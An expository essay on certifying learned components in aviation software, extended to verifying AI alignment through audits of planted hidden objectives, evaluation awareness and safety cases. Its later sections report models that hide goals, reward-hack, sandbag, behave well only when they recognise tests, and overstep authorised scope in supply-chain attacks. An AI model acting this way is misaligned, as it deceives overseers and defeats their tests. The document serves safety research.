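Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are less complex to verify than the network. If they cannot, the architecture only moves the verification problem to the monitors and backup. For the system state they often can, since checking a position against a boundary takes a few lines of code that DO-178C already covers. Monitors on inputs and internal state are harder, because deciding whether an image resembles the training data is a task without a clear specification. The taxiing design limits this problem by using the image check only in recovery. Lazarus (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, instead trains the switch itself. The trained switch did better in experiments than a human-engineered one, but it is another learned component that somebody has to verify.

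There must also be a safe fallback that does not share the network's faults. On Ariane 501, the backup unit had the same fault as the active one. A taxiing aircraft can brake, and an aircraft can climb away from many failed landings, but one that is low on fuel may have no safe alternative to landing. Engineers can restrict the network to states from which the fallback works, as Singletary and colleagues do. This limits where the system can operate, and the benefit of using a network may disappear if there are few such states.

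A cautious monitor will sometimes stop the aircraft unnecessarily. With one check per second and one false halt in 10,000 checks, about 3 per cent of five-minute taxi runs would include an unnecessary stop. Some of these stops would be on a runway that another aircraft needs, so availability is partly a safety matter. The slow command and choosing the most confident monitor reduce the number of stops, but they cannot remove uncertainty. In the earlier example, suppose the aircraft has only the inertial monitor and starts from an exactly known position. After about 23 seconds at 10 metres per second, the monitor's possible error and the sideways drift add up to 8 metres. The system must then halt the aircraft even if it is exactly on the centreline.

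The hardest condition to meet is an independent check on perception. A monitor can do a cruder job than the network it checks, which partly explains why an aircraft might still need a camera network when GPS can tell whether it is on the centreline. The monitor only has to detect large errors, and it can let the system operate only while the monitor's own data are good. The conventional obstacle detector that Salay and Czarnecki suggest for cars could check a pedestrian-recognition network in this way, as long as it is acceptable for the car to stop for every obstacle.

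Known facts about the scene can sometimes replace a second sensor. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* warns that a network can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, so the uncertainty it outputs is not a sufficient check. The paper therefore adapts a method that satellite receivers use to detect a faulty signal. The network locates the runway's four corners, which gives eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The program finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the known runway's corners should then appear, and rejects the result if the mismatch is too large for the network's uncertainty. A confident error in one corner is easier to reject, because the mismatch is large compared with the small uncertainty.

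With only two spare coordinates, many errors can go undetected. If all four corners shift as they would if the aircraft were in a different position, the mismatch stays close to zero. For example, if the network located a parallel runway of the same size instead of the intended one, the corners would be consistent with each other, and only information from outside the image, such as a GPS position, could reveal the mistake.

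## What aviation guidance asks of trained models

Four runway corners can fit together and still belong to the wrong runway, so a regulator approving a camera network will want evidence about the network as well as its monitor. EASA, the European regulator, has published a long list of such evidence. It names the absence of unintended behaviour as a challenge, but it mostly asks developers for evidence about their data, the network's average performance and its response to disturbances. The FAA has so far decided project by project, and it uses the term "unintended behaviour" in a different sense.

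### EASA's objectives

EASA sets out its expectations in non-binding concept papers, which a company can use to plan the approval of a learned component until formal rules exist. The first, from December 2021, covered applications that assist a human. Among the difficulties of machine learning, it listed the lack of a guarantee that a network has no "unintended function". The second issue, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024 and lists "absence of 'unintended behaviour'" beside robustness among the challenges it addresses. "Behaviour" suits a network better, because "function" suggests a separate piece like line 7 of the horn program, and the two-neuron network goes wrong through neurons that it needs.

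EASA's main response is learning assurance, which it defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. After these corrections, the component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise sufficiently to new data and be sufficiently robust. DO-178C calls for evidence that software meets its requirements and for confidence that it has no unintended functionality. The definition of learning assurance includes no equivalent to the second of these.

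Developers start by describing the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they design the learned component. For a runway detector, the parameters of this domain might include distance, time of day and visibility. EASA suggests adding sensor properties, such as brightness, contrast and the blur from a vibrating camera. Experts then review whether the parameters and their ranges are correct and complete. They would not think to list a small yellow square on the tarmac as a parameter, just as they would not think to include it as a factor in an invariance test.

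The data must represent this domain. Developers have to know where each item came from, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. They also have to remove unwanted bias, which can conflict with the requirement that the data be representative. If grass borders most runways and few taxiways, a representative set of images will contain the correlation from which the network learns its shortcut. Developers can deliberately remove that correlation only if they know about it, and removing it makes the data less representative.

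Data preparation can also either remove misleading cues or add them. EASA gives the example of cropping an image to remove irrelevant information. This would have removed the source tag from the horse photographs, but the plain border around the aeroplanes came from preparing the data. EASA asks developers to document such operations and to check that the data still meet their requirements after each one. A border added to every image might pass that check, because it does not make any single image wrong.

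Two more objectives cover derived requirements, which arise during development and may not trace to a higher-level requirement. Developers have to pass these to the safety assessors and document any effect on the assessment. The engineers who found line 7 and decided to keep it would have done much the same. But a shortcut that a network picks up in training never appears as a requirement, so the developers have nothing to pass on.

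After training a network, the developers measure its performance on independent data and state a bound on how much worse it could do in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the evidence for such a bound is usually a mixture of extensive testing and theoretical analysis. The simplest kind of bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a detector fails on 2 per cent of 10,000 independent test images, then with 99 per cent confidence its true failure rate on images from the same source is below about 3.5 per cent. A copy of the network with the yellow-square backdoor would get the same bound.

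Robustness evidence covers small input changes, noise, and adverse or unusual situations. It can reveal that a network reacts to faint disturbances, but a network that relies on grass may be very stable under all these conditions.

The guidance on explainability comes closest to covering how the network reaches its answers. EASA separates explanations for pilots and other users from explanations for developers, certifiers and accident investigators. Explanations for the second group should help them establish which parts of the input cause an output, notice undesirable bias, and find regions where the model does badly. A heatmap concentrated on the verge could reveal the grass shortcut, within the limits shown by the experiments with hospital tags and blurred backgrounds. But an explanation of the model's output on an ordinary image cannot show a response to a trigger that the image doesn't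 contain.

EASA's last group of measures, safety risk mitigation, is for cases where developers cannot open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all the agency's objectives and may have to deal with the remaining risk in some other way. A run-time monitor is an obvious option, but it supports only the weaker claim that unintended behaviour does no harm.

### Limits on what EASA will accept

EASA warns in the concept paper that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives, so it restricts where developers may use learned components. At first, for supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, it will accept no component that contains items at assurance levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, it will accept only Level D. It plans to revisit these limits as experience grows.

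The concept paper also rules out a common practice with conventional equipment, where engineers may develop redundant parts of a critical system to a lower assurance level than the system as a whole. Engineers cannot use a lower level for each of three learned components on the grounds that the components check each other.

A second scale measures autonomy. At Level 1 the system supports a person who takes all the actions, and at Level 2 it can act under a person's full oversight. At Level 3 it has full authority, with remote supervision or none. The 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) for later.

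EASA began to turn the guidance into rules in November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Unintended behaviour is harder to control with either. The Boeing collision-avoidance network learned by reinforcement in a simulator, so there was no labelled data set to inspect. Reviewers of such a network have to examine the simulated encounters and the rewards, but a reward for keeping 2,000 metres away does not specify which turn the network should make. At Level 3, there may also be no pilot to notice an unexpected turn.

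### The joint standard

Airlines and manufacturers work in both Europe and the United States, so they want a single standard for learned components that both regulators accept, as they accept DO-178C for software. A committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, has been working on one since 2019. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

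In its 2021 statement of concerns, the committee writes of "minimizing" unintended behaviours, which are difficult to predict and detect with conventional verification, and attributes some of them to gaps in the training data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft standard uses much the same concepts as EASA. Developers follow a W-shaped path. The first V runs from requirements through data and training to a verified model, and the second from that model to verified equipment on the aircraft. Developers must check that the model on the aircraft's computer still behaves like the trained one. They can do this only after integration, because checks on individual software and hardware items cannot establish it.

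The committee has agreed on guidance for levels C and D but not yet for A and B, where DO-178C requires the most structural coverage. The draft therefore leaves out the systems for which the absence of unintended functions matters most.

The committee has also repeatedly needed more time. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of the committee's documents gave 31 December 2026. Kirov's 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, described the standard as still in development.

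### What the FAA means by unintended behaviour

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles instead of detailed objectives. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, the FAA wants to use existing certification methods wherever they work, begin with narrow applications of low criticality, and approve models that stay fixed after training before any that continue to learn in service. It expects applicants to show that a system's decisions trace to requirements. General Electric engineers, in work described below, cite the FAA as accepting in the same roadmap that the parts of a network cannot always be traced to requirements.

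The FAA has also objected to the emphasis on development processes in the draft joint standard. It would rather evaluate the trained model itself. In meetings with industry, it has listed the characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- how closely the output agrees with the expected output;
- the model's behaviour, intended and unintended;
- the expected error in use;
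- the statistical confidence in the output;
- how much the output changes when the input changes;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

Intended behaviour here means the model's output for inputs inside its operational design domain. Unintended behaviour means its output for inputs outside that domain.

The two-neuron network shows how much this differs from the usage in software certification. If the domain allows s from −1 to 1, it contains the input a = 0.2, s = 1, and the output of 1.2 is intended behaviour with an error of 0.8. If the developer restricts the domain to s = 0, the same output for the same input becomes unintended, although the network has not changed. A runway image with a yellow square would probably lie inside any domain defined by light, weather and surface, so the backdoor's wrong answer would also be an error in intended behaviour.

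Under this definition, a developer can demonstrate fairly directly that a network has no unintended behaviour, by showing that the system never uses the network's output outside the domain. An input monitor could prevent such use if it reliably recognises the boundary. But this demonstration does not cover surplus behaviour within the domain, which has to be detected using the other items on the FAA's list. Testing for the item on changes to the input would reveal the fault in the two-neuron network if the tester varied s at small values of a.

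### Innocuity for a battery monitor

The FAA and NASA have been considering the Overarching Properties (Intent, Correctness and Innocuity) as another way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from a French research programme, calls them too abstract to be an actionable and complete means of compliance, and says engineers are expected to refine them for machine learning. Engineers at General Electric have attempted this in two FAA-sponsored reports, neither of which is FAA policy.

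Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, chose a system whose failures have only minor consequences. In it, a battery keeps a flight recorder running for several minutes after the aircraft loses its normal power supply. One network estimates the charge left in the battery and another estimates its long-term wear. These estimates can avoid unnecessary charging cycles and so lengthen the time between maintenance. They treat each network, with a filter in front of it that blocks unusual inputs, as a single component. They apply the Overarching Properties to these components and the ordinary standards to everything else.

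For Intent, developers have to show, among other things, that the training data contain no malicious examples. This is hard to show, since a few hundred documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. For Correctness, developers have to show that the component meets its requirements on a separate dataset, and that this dataset adequately represents the operating conditions.

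Innocuity was the most awkward property to argue for, because nobody can identify the surplus parts of a network. Paul and colleagues therefore use an argument that doesn't require identifying them. It has two premises: that the safety assessment finds every failure mode with an unacceptable impact, and that the component's requirements mitigate all of these. If both hold and the component meets its requirements, nothing in it can have an unacceptable impact. They call this "an ad-hoc solution" because they have no principled way to find the surplus parts.

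### Innocuity at the highest assurance level

In the second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the centreline after touchdown, a function whose failure could be catastrophic. They assume that the system needs Level A and may have no human supervisor. EASA's initial limits would exclude it on both counts.

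The aircraft has cameras on its nose and on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, where a filter rejects unusual images and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading angle. The flight management system, which plans and guides the flight, combines the three results and commands the autopilot.

As an example of such a network, the engineers used a public one that other researchers had trained on about 179,000 simulated images of a single runway, seen from the right wing. Those researchers had reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey values so that they could analyse the network with Marabou, the verifier that later found violations in Boeing's collision-avoidance network. The runway network's mean squared error on test images, summed over its two outputs, was between 2.7 and 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night.

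With the battery monitor, the requirements on the component itself had to mitigate every failure. That is impossible here, because a network can give a wrong answer on a perfectly ordinary image, and nothing inside the perception unit can tell that the answer is wrong. Paul and colleagues therefore allow mitigation further downstream. With its definitions and assumptions written out, their argument runs:

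1. An unacceptable impact is anything that can violate the safety assessment of the system containing the component.
2. A failure condition is any behaviour of the component that can contribute to an unacceptable impact, even if the component is working as designed.
3. The component's safety assessment identifies every failure condition.
4. For each failure condition identified, a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output mitigates the effect.
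5. The component and that equipment meet these requirements.
6. Therefore no behaviour of the component has an unacceptable impact.
7. Therefore no part of the component that its requirements do not call for has an unacceptable impact, which is Innocuity.

The reasoning is a proof by contradiction. Suppose some surplus part of the network could cause an unacceptable impact. It could do so only through the component's behavior, and that behavior would by definition be a failure condition. The assessors would have identified that condition, and a verified requirement would have mitigated it, so the impact could not occur.

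The argument is valid, and it doesn't require anyone to find the surplus part. It also allows harmless surplus, as Innocuity should. The engineers' printed example requirements cover only the angle between the aircraft and the runway, so the sideways distance is, strictly speaking, a function with no printed requirement. This is presumably an oversight in the illustration. DO-178C would require someone to write the missing requirement, but under this argument the distance output could stay because the assessors considered what happens when it is wrong.

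**Identifying every failure condition.** Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that an assessment has found every failure condition of a system operating in the real world. They list six for the runway system and say the list is incomplete. How serious the incompleteness is depends on which conditions the list contains.

If the assessors list causes, the premise is nearly as hard to establish as the absence of unintended functions. The engineers' two conditions for the network itself are both causes: a failure under common noise or distortion that the training data lacked, and a change in the input over time, for example after someone recalibrates a sensor. Neither covers a network that follows the grass on a clear day.

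If the assessors list effects, the premise becomes much easier to satisfy. The network affects the aircraft only through two numbers, and each can be right, wrong or missing. The conditions listed for the perception units, loss of steering data and misleading steering data, are effects of this kind. Shortcuts and backdoors both fall under misleading data, even if nobody has imagined them. But the mitigation then has to work against any misleading output, whatever caused it.

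To mitigate noise and distortion, the engineers require training data that include all known, non-adversarial variations in the input. This would not help with the yellow square, which is adversarial and unknown to the developers. The requirement also applies only to training, so meeting it does not show that the trained network handles the variations. For misleading output in general, the engineers rely on redundancy. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

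Redundancy helps only if the units fail at different times. Suppose each of three networks is wrong on one image in 1,000. If the errors are independent, at least two networks are wrong on the same image about three times in a million. If one error in ten comes from something that misleads all three, such as a shadow across the runway, all three are wrong together about 100 times in a million. Networks with the same training data might well share such weaknesses. If they all follow the edge of the grass, they will agree and the system will give no warning.

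The rule also requires all three networks to disagree, so two networks that make the same mistake do not trigger the announcement, even if the third is right. A single cycle of agreement restarts the count. If a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 35 metres per second with its heading 3 degrees off moves about 1.8 metres sideways before the announcement. If it lasts a full second, the aircraft moves about 18 metres, which is beyond the edge of a runway 30 metres wide. Without a human supervisor, some other equipment has to act on the announcement.

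Paul and colleagues offer the rule as a simple notional example and say other methods are possible. An independent check, such as a GPS position, would handle the shared errors better. With that check, their argument would depend on the same conditions as run-time assurance, and its premises would contain little about the network.

The engineers leave questions closely related to these premises for future work: how to define an unusual input for the filter, how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data represent complicated operating conditions, and how to detect a network's failures while it runs. They also mention 2024 work by Späth and Daw, who look for unintended behaviour by analysing unseen points within the operating conditions. Analysing sampled points could support the claim that the assessment is complete, but could not prove it.

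### Staying at low criticality

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) avoid most of these difficulties by restricting the network to low-criticality uses. They argue that such a system can meet all the objectives of the existing standards if its developers follow a suitable workflow. Level D software needs no structural coverage, so the developers don't need a substitute for it.

Collins Aerospace has tried this route with the FAA. Its function recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company chose a Level D function so that both sides could work out what evidence to require without exposing flights to much risk. Collins described the network, its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then recorded the agreed method of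 compliance in an issue paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions in a particular project.

The restriction amounts to an Innocuity argument based on effects. The assessors assume that the advice may be wrong for any reason, including an unintended function, and find that the consequence is still minor because the pilots decide. They don't need to list every cause or know the network's internals. But the conclusion depends on the pilots treating the output as advice. If they came to accept every recommendation without checking, or if a later version sent the altitude straight to the autopilot, the assessors would have to classify the failure again.

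This route is not available for the runway alignment system, because an error during landing can destroy the aircraft however the developers built the component. The FAA and EASA both hope to move to more critical functions as they gain experience, but safe service at Level D would provide limited evidence for such a step. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours in a year with a learned component and none had a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate of one in a million hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. A poor altitude recommendation may also go unnoticed, so a year without reported failures could still include some.

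## Absence of unintended function as a model for verifying AI alignment

Collins Aerospace could put its altitude function into service because a pilot decides what to do with each recommendation. Developers of general-purpose language models have less of that protection, because their models write and run software, use outside tools and work for long stretches without anyone approving each step. The developers therefore want evidence that the model is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. In particular, they want to show that it has no hidden goal, an aim that nobody meant to give it and that ordinary testing does not reveal.

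This claim and the one in airborne software have the same form:

- Absence of unintended function: there is no behaviour that the system shows in service and that its requirements do not call for.
- Absence of a hidden goal: there is no goal that the model pursues in use and that its developers did not mean it to have.

The claims that a system has no unintended functions and that an AI model is aligned are both claims that something does not exist. One confirmed example refutes such a claim, while a failed search supports it only to the extent that the search would probably have found an example if one existed. Both claims also depend on knowing what people intend, and people have written down only part of what they intend for a language model.

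Neither claim implies the other. The runway network that follows the grass has an unintended function, but nobody would say it has a goal. A model with a hidden goal might do everything its developers ask for a long time because doing so serves the goal, and it would show no unintended function until it had an opportunity to pursue the goal directly. If it never acted on the goal in any condition of use, the goal would be harmless, and a certifier working with Innocuity could ignore it. But developers have to judge this before release, and a hidden goal is a reason to expect bad behaviour in exactly the conditions they didn't test.

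### Counterparts for requirements, tracing, coverage and innocuity

Each element of the aviation method has at least a partial counterpart in work on alignment.

| Certification | Nearest counterpart for a language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Written rules of conduct, example conversations, and the scores that the model receives in training | They cover a small part of what users ask for, and the scores may reward something else |
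| Trace from code to requirement | Trace from a behaviour to the training data behind it | Nothing corresponds to it for a single weight |
| Structural coverage | Number and variety of test scenarios | There is no total to measure against |
| Innocuity | Evidence that the model could do no serious harm even if it had a hidden goal | Someone has to bound the harm for every tool and task |

The scores deserve attention because they shape the model more directly than the written rules do. A model that learns by reinforcement may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training has then taught it something the rules forbid, much as a reward for keeping 2,000 metres away taught the Boeing network to make turns its engineers did not expect.

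Coverage has the weakest counterpart in alignment testing. Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations with a model and rates how worrying the answers are, comes with seed instructions that describe scenarios. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) ran it with 106 of them and found that they concentrate on a fairly narrow range of situations, mostly chances for serious sabotage. An engineer could check the horn program's tests against its six executable statements and see that they had missed one. Nobody has a list of situations to check the 106 scenarios against, so nobody can say how many they missed.

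Innocuity carries over best to AI alignment. Researchers on AI control, who look for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, try to show that the model cannot do certain things, whatever its goals. Similarly, Cofer's run-time monitors do not depend on what the taxiing network computes.

### Auditing games

To test whether a hidden goal can be detected, researchers train one into a model and ask others to look for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues summarise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and then to conceal it. Three of the four teams that searched for the objective without knowing it found it. One method in the study was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, since it may reveal there what it has learned to hide in its answers.

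Results depend on what the model hides and on how much access the auditors have. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had auditors look for models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator and gives it many models to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, need a particular context.

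The researchers planted each behaviour in one set of models by training them on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They planted it in another set by training them on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the assistant had displayed it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. Some were only shown evasive answers, while others were also penalised for confessing, which worked better. The combinations make 56 models.

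The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. One such tool, prefilling, makes the model begin its answer with words the investigator chooses. Another, text completion, gives the model raw text to continue outside the chat format. For the most successful versions of these tools, another language model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. After each investigation, Claude submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each model had 16 runs with each tool.

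| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The way a model acquired its behaviour mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. The best tool's 58 per cent is an average over all four groups of models. It reached 86.6 and 82.6 per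 cent on the two groups trained on documents, and therefore averaged about 31 per cent on the two trained on conversations.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group a future model with a real hidden goal would resemble. Such a model might be harder to audit than any of the groups, because the models in them learned their behaviours from narrow, deliberate training, which leaves readable traces. A goal that emerged from ordinary training could be spread more widely through the network.

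Tools that read or alter the model's activations did less well than the best of the other tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, and lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. They did help in particular cases, such as a behaviour in which the model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest group, plain chat identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs and a sparse autoencoder in 8, because the autoencoder showed active features about government and regulation, which gave the investigator a subject to ask about. Prefilling and text completion with generated prompts each identified it in 15.

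The investigator often failed to identify a model's behavior even when the tools provided good evidence. One model had learned to write programs that passed the given test cases without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. When a coverage report marks line 7, the engineer knows to ask why that line is there. The audit tools indicated only a subject, so the investigator still had to think of the right hypothesis.

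These success rates are for models that all contain a planted behaviour. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and if nine out of ten guesses are wrong, somebody has to investigate nine false alarms. Suppose, generously, that an audit never raises a false alarm and finds hidden goals 58 per cent of the time. If a developer initially put the chance of a hidden goal at 10 per cent, an audit that found nothing would lower it to about 4.5 per cent. With a detection rate of 22 per cent, the chance would still be 8 per cent.

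Tests of released models have the narrower purpose of measuring how often a model misbehaves in situations that the testers chose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in a different simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install.

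Both results can be correct, because a model may overstep less often in everyday programming and more often when it has a chance to attack something. But a certifier who had seen only one of them would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about whether the newer model stays within its scope.

### Models that recognise a test

These audits depend on a model behaving the same way under investigation as it does in use. A language model may not, because it can recognise text that looks like a test and may have learned to behave well in tests. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said they will also know that somebody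 is probably monitoring their reasoning.

A fixed perception network does not change its behaviour because it is being tested. It may do better on simulated runways than on real ones, but only because the images differ. Ordinary software behaves differently under test if someone writes code to make it do so. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them, which regulators exposed in 2015. That function was in identifiable code, so an engineer could have found it by comparing the code with the legal requirements. A language model can acquire a similar function without anyone writing or wanting it, and the function need not be located in any particular set of weights.

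Suppose a model oversteps its authority in one of every 100 tasks that it takes to be real, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 99 per cent of tests. It would overstep in one test in 10,000, so it would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If it passed, the testers would use the 3/n rule to put its failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but its failure rate in use would be 1 per cent. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident of the wrong figure.

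A model should do a task the same way whether or not the task is a test, so an invariance test is possible in principle. The tester has to change the model's estimate that it is being tested while leaving the task unchanged. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) suggests editing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, so that the model appears to have concluded that the situation is real. Another method, called steering, takes the difference between the model's activations on pairs of contrasting prompts and adds that difference to its activations while it works. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in its Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering proved more effective than complex methods.

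Steering can also produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct that they had not engaged in, and the investigator lost time on the false leads. If a model misbehaves only when steered to believe that it is in real use, the misbehaviour might show what it would do in real use, or the steering might have disturbed something else in the model.

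According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI's guidelines say that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which work cannot proceed. The most direct sign of recognition is a remark in the chain of thought. A model that recognises tests without writing this down would stay under any such threshold, which is one reason to protect the chain of thought. The guidelines recommend hiding it from the automated graders that score the model, because a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn to write something else.

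OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably someone can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a tension in the model of that name, which OpenAI calls its most aligned so far but whose chain of thought has become harder to monitor. Better scores on alignment tests are weaker evidence of alignment if testers are also becoming less able to tell whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

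### Proving a negative from a model's internals

One response is to examine a model's internal processing instead of its behaviour. A deceptive system can tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder, so inspecting that processing should show what the system is actually doing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He also argued that AI's opacity already keeps it out of many safety-critical uses, because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour.

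Nanda once held this view but later rejected it. He accepts that behaviour alone is weak evidence, but objects that people who demand rigour from behavioural tests do not hold interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and errors in the available tools rule out very confident conclusions, even if the model does nothing to hide its thoughts. He particularly stresses the difficulty of proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence for or against a given hypothesis about a model, but to show that it contains no machinery for deception, they would have to know that they had not missed any. Nanda asks whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model would be enough. He concludes that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to give highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people, loosely defining "highly reliable" as a 99.9 per cent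 chance of stopping a catastrophe.

A reader of the essay suggested that someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, where deception might be. The aim would be to build a model that lacks a hidden goal rather than to search for one, which is also the idea behind removing backdoors without finding them. Another commenter replied that he knew of no published explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it described. Another objection was that a reconstruction can carry more information than its labels suggest, for example in the exact strengths of the approved features.

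Nanda concludes that developers should combine imperfect methods whose errors are not closely related. The *AuditBench* results fit this. The autoencoder found some things that chat had missed, but it would have done badly as the only defence. By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped seeking a complete account of a model's workings and turned to methods whose usefulness it could check on current models. Enumerating features would have been the closest equivalent to tracing code, so at least one leading group no longer plans to use the most literal version of the aviation method.

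### Safety cases for frontier models

The safety case, a less literal version of this model, has become popular. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) names aviation and nuclear power among the industries that use them. According to the 2024 paper, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas without one an outside critic has to show that the system is dangerous.

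Writing the argument out also exposes its premises. Paul and colleagues' Innocuity argument for the runway system was valuable because, once it was written down, anyone could see that its conclusion depended on identifying all the failure conditions. Joshua Clymer, who has written on AI safety cases, expects most of their value to come from this kind of clarity. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes his example of a gap they reveal, a fault too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. If a model turned hostile in one conversation in ten million, a million test conversations would probably miss it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would see it about ten times daily. The same discussion warns that a team assigned to argue that a system is safe may look for reasons to believe it.

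The arguments mostly do not rely on the claim that a model has no hidden goal. The simplest is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever its goals. AISI once considered this sufficient for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because models then lacked the required abilities. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" on its own scale for cyber capability, a level Mint describes as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without a person directing each step.

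Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) deals with models that hide their abilities and objectives and covertly pursue misaligned goals. It introduces a report, written with AISI and others, that considers whether a model can scheme, whether it could do harm by scheming, and whether it could get round the safeguards. A favourable answer to any of these questions would help even if nobody could inspect the model's goals. The researchers said that their sketch lacked crucial details that a strong case would need. Anthropic has sketched cases for a harder situation, in which developers cannot rule out that a model can deliberately underperform on capability tests and undermine monitoring. The evidence for inability is then suspect too, because the model may have chosen to fail the tests.

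OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges with each rise in capability. The guidelines cover only training, not the company's internal use of models or their release to customers.

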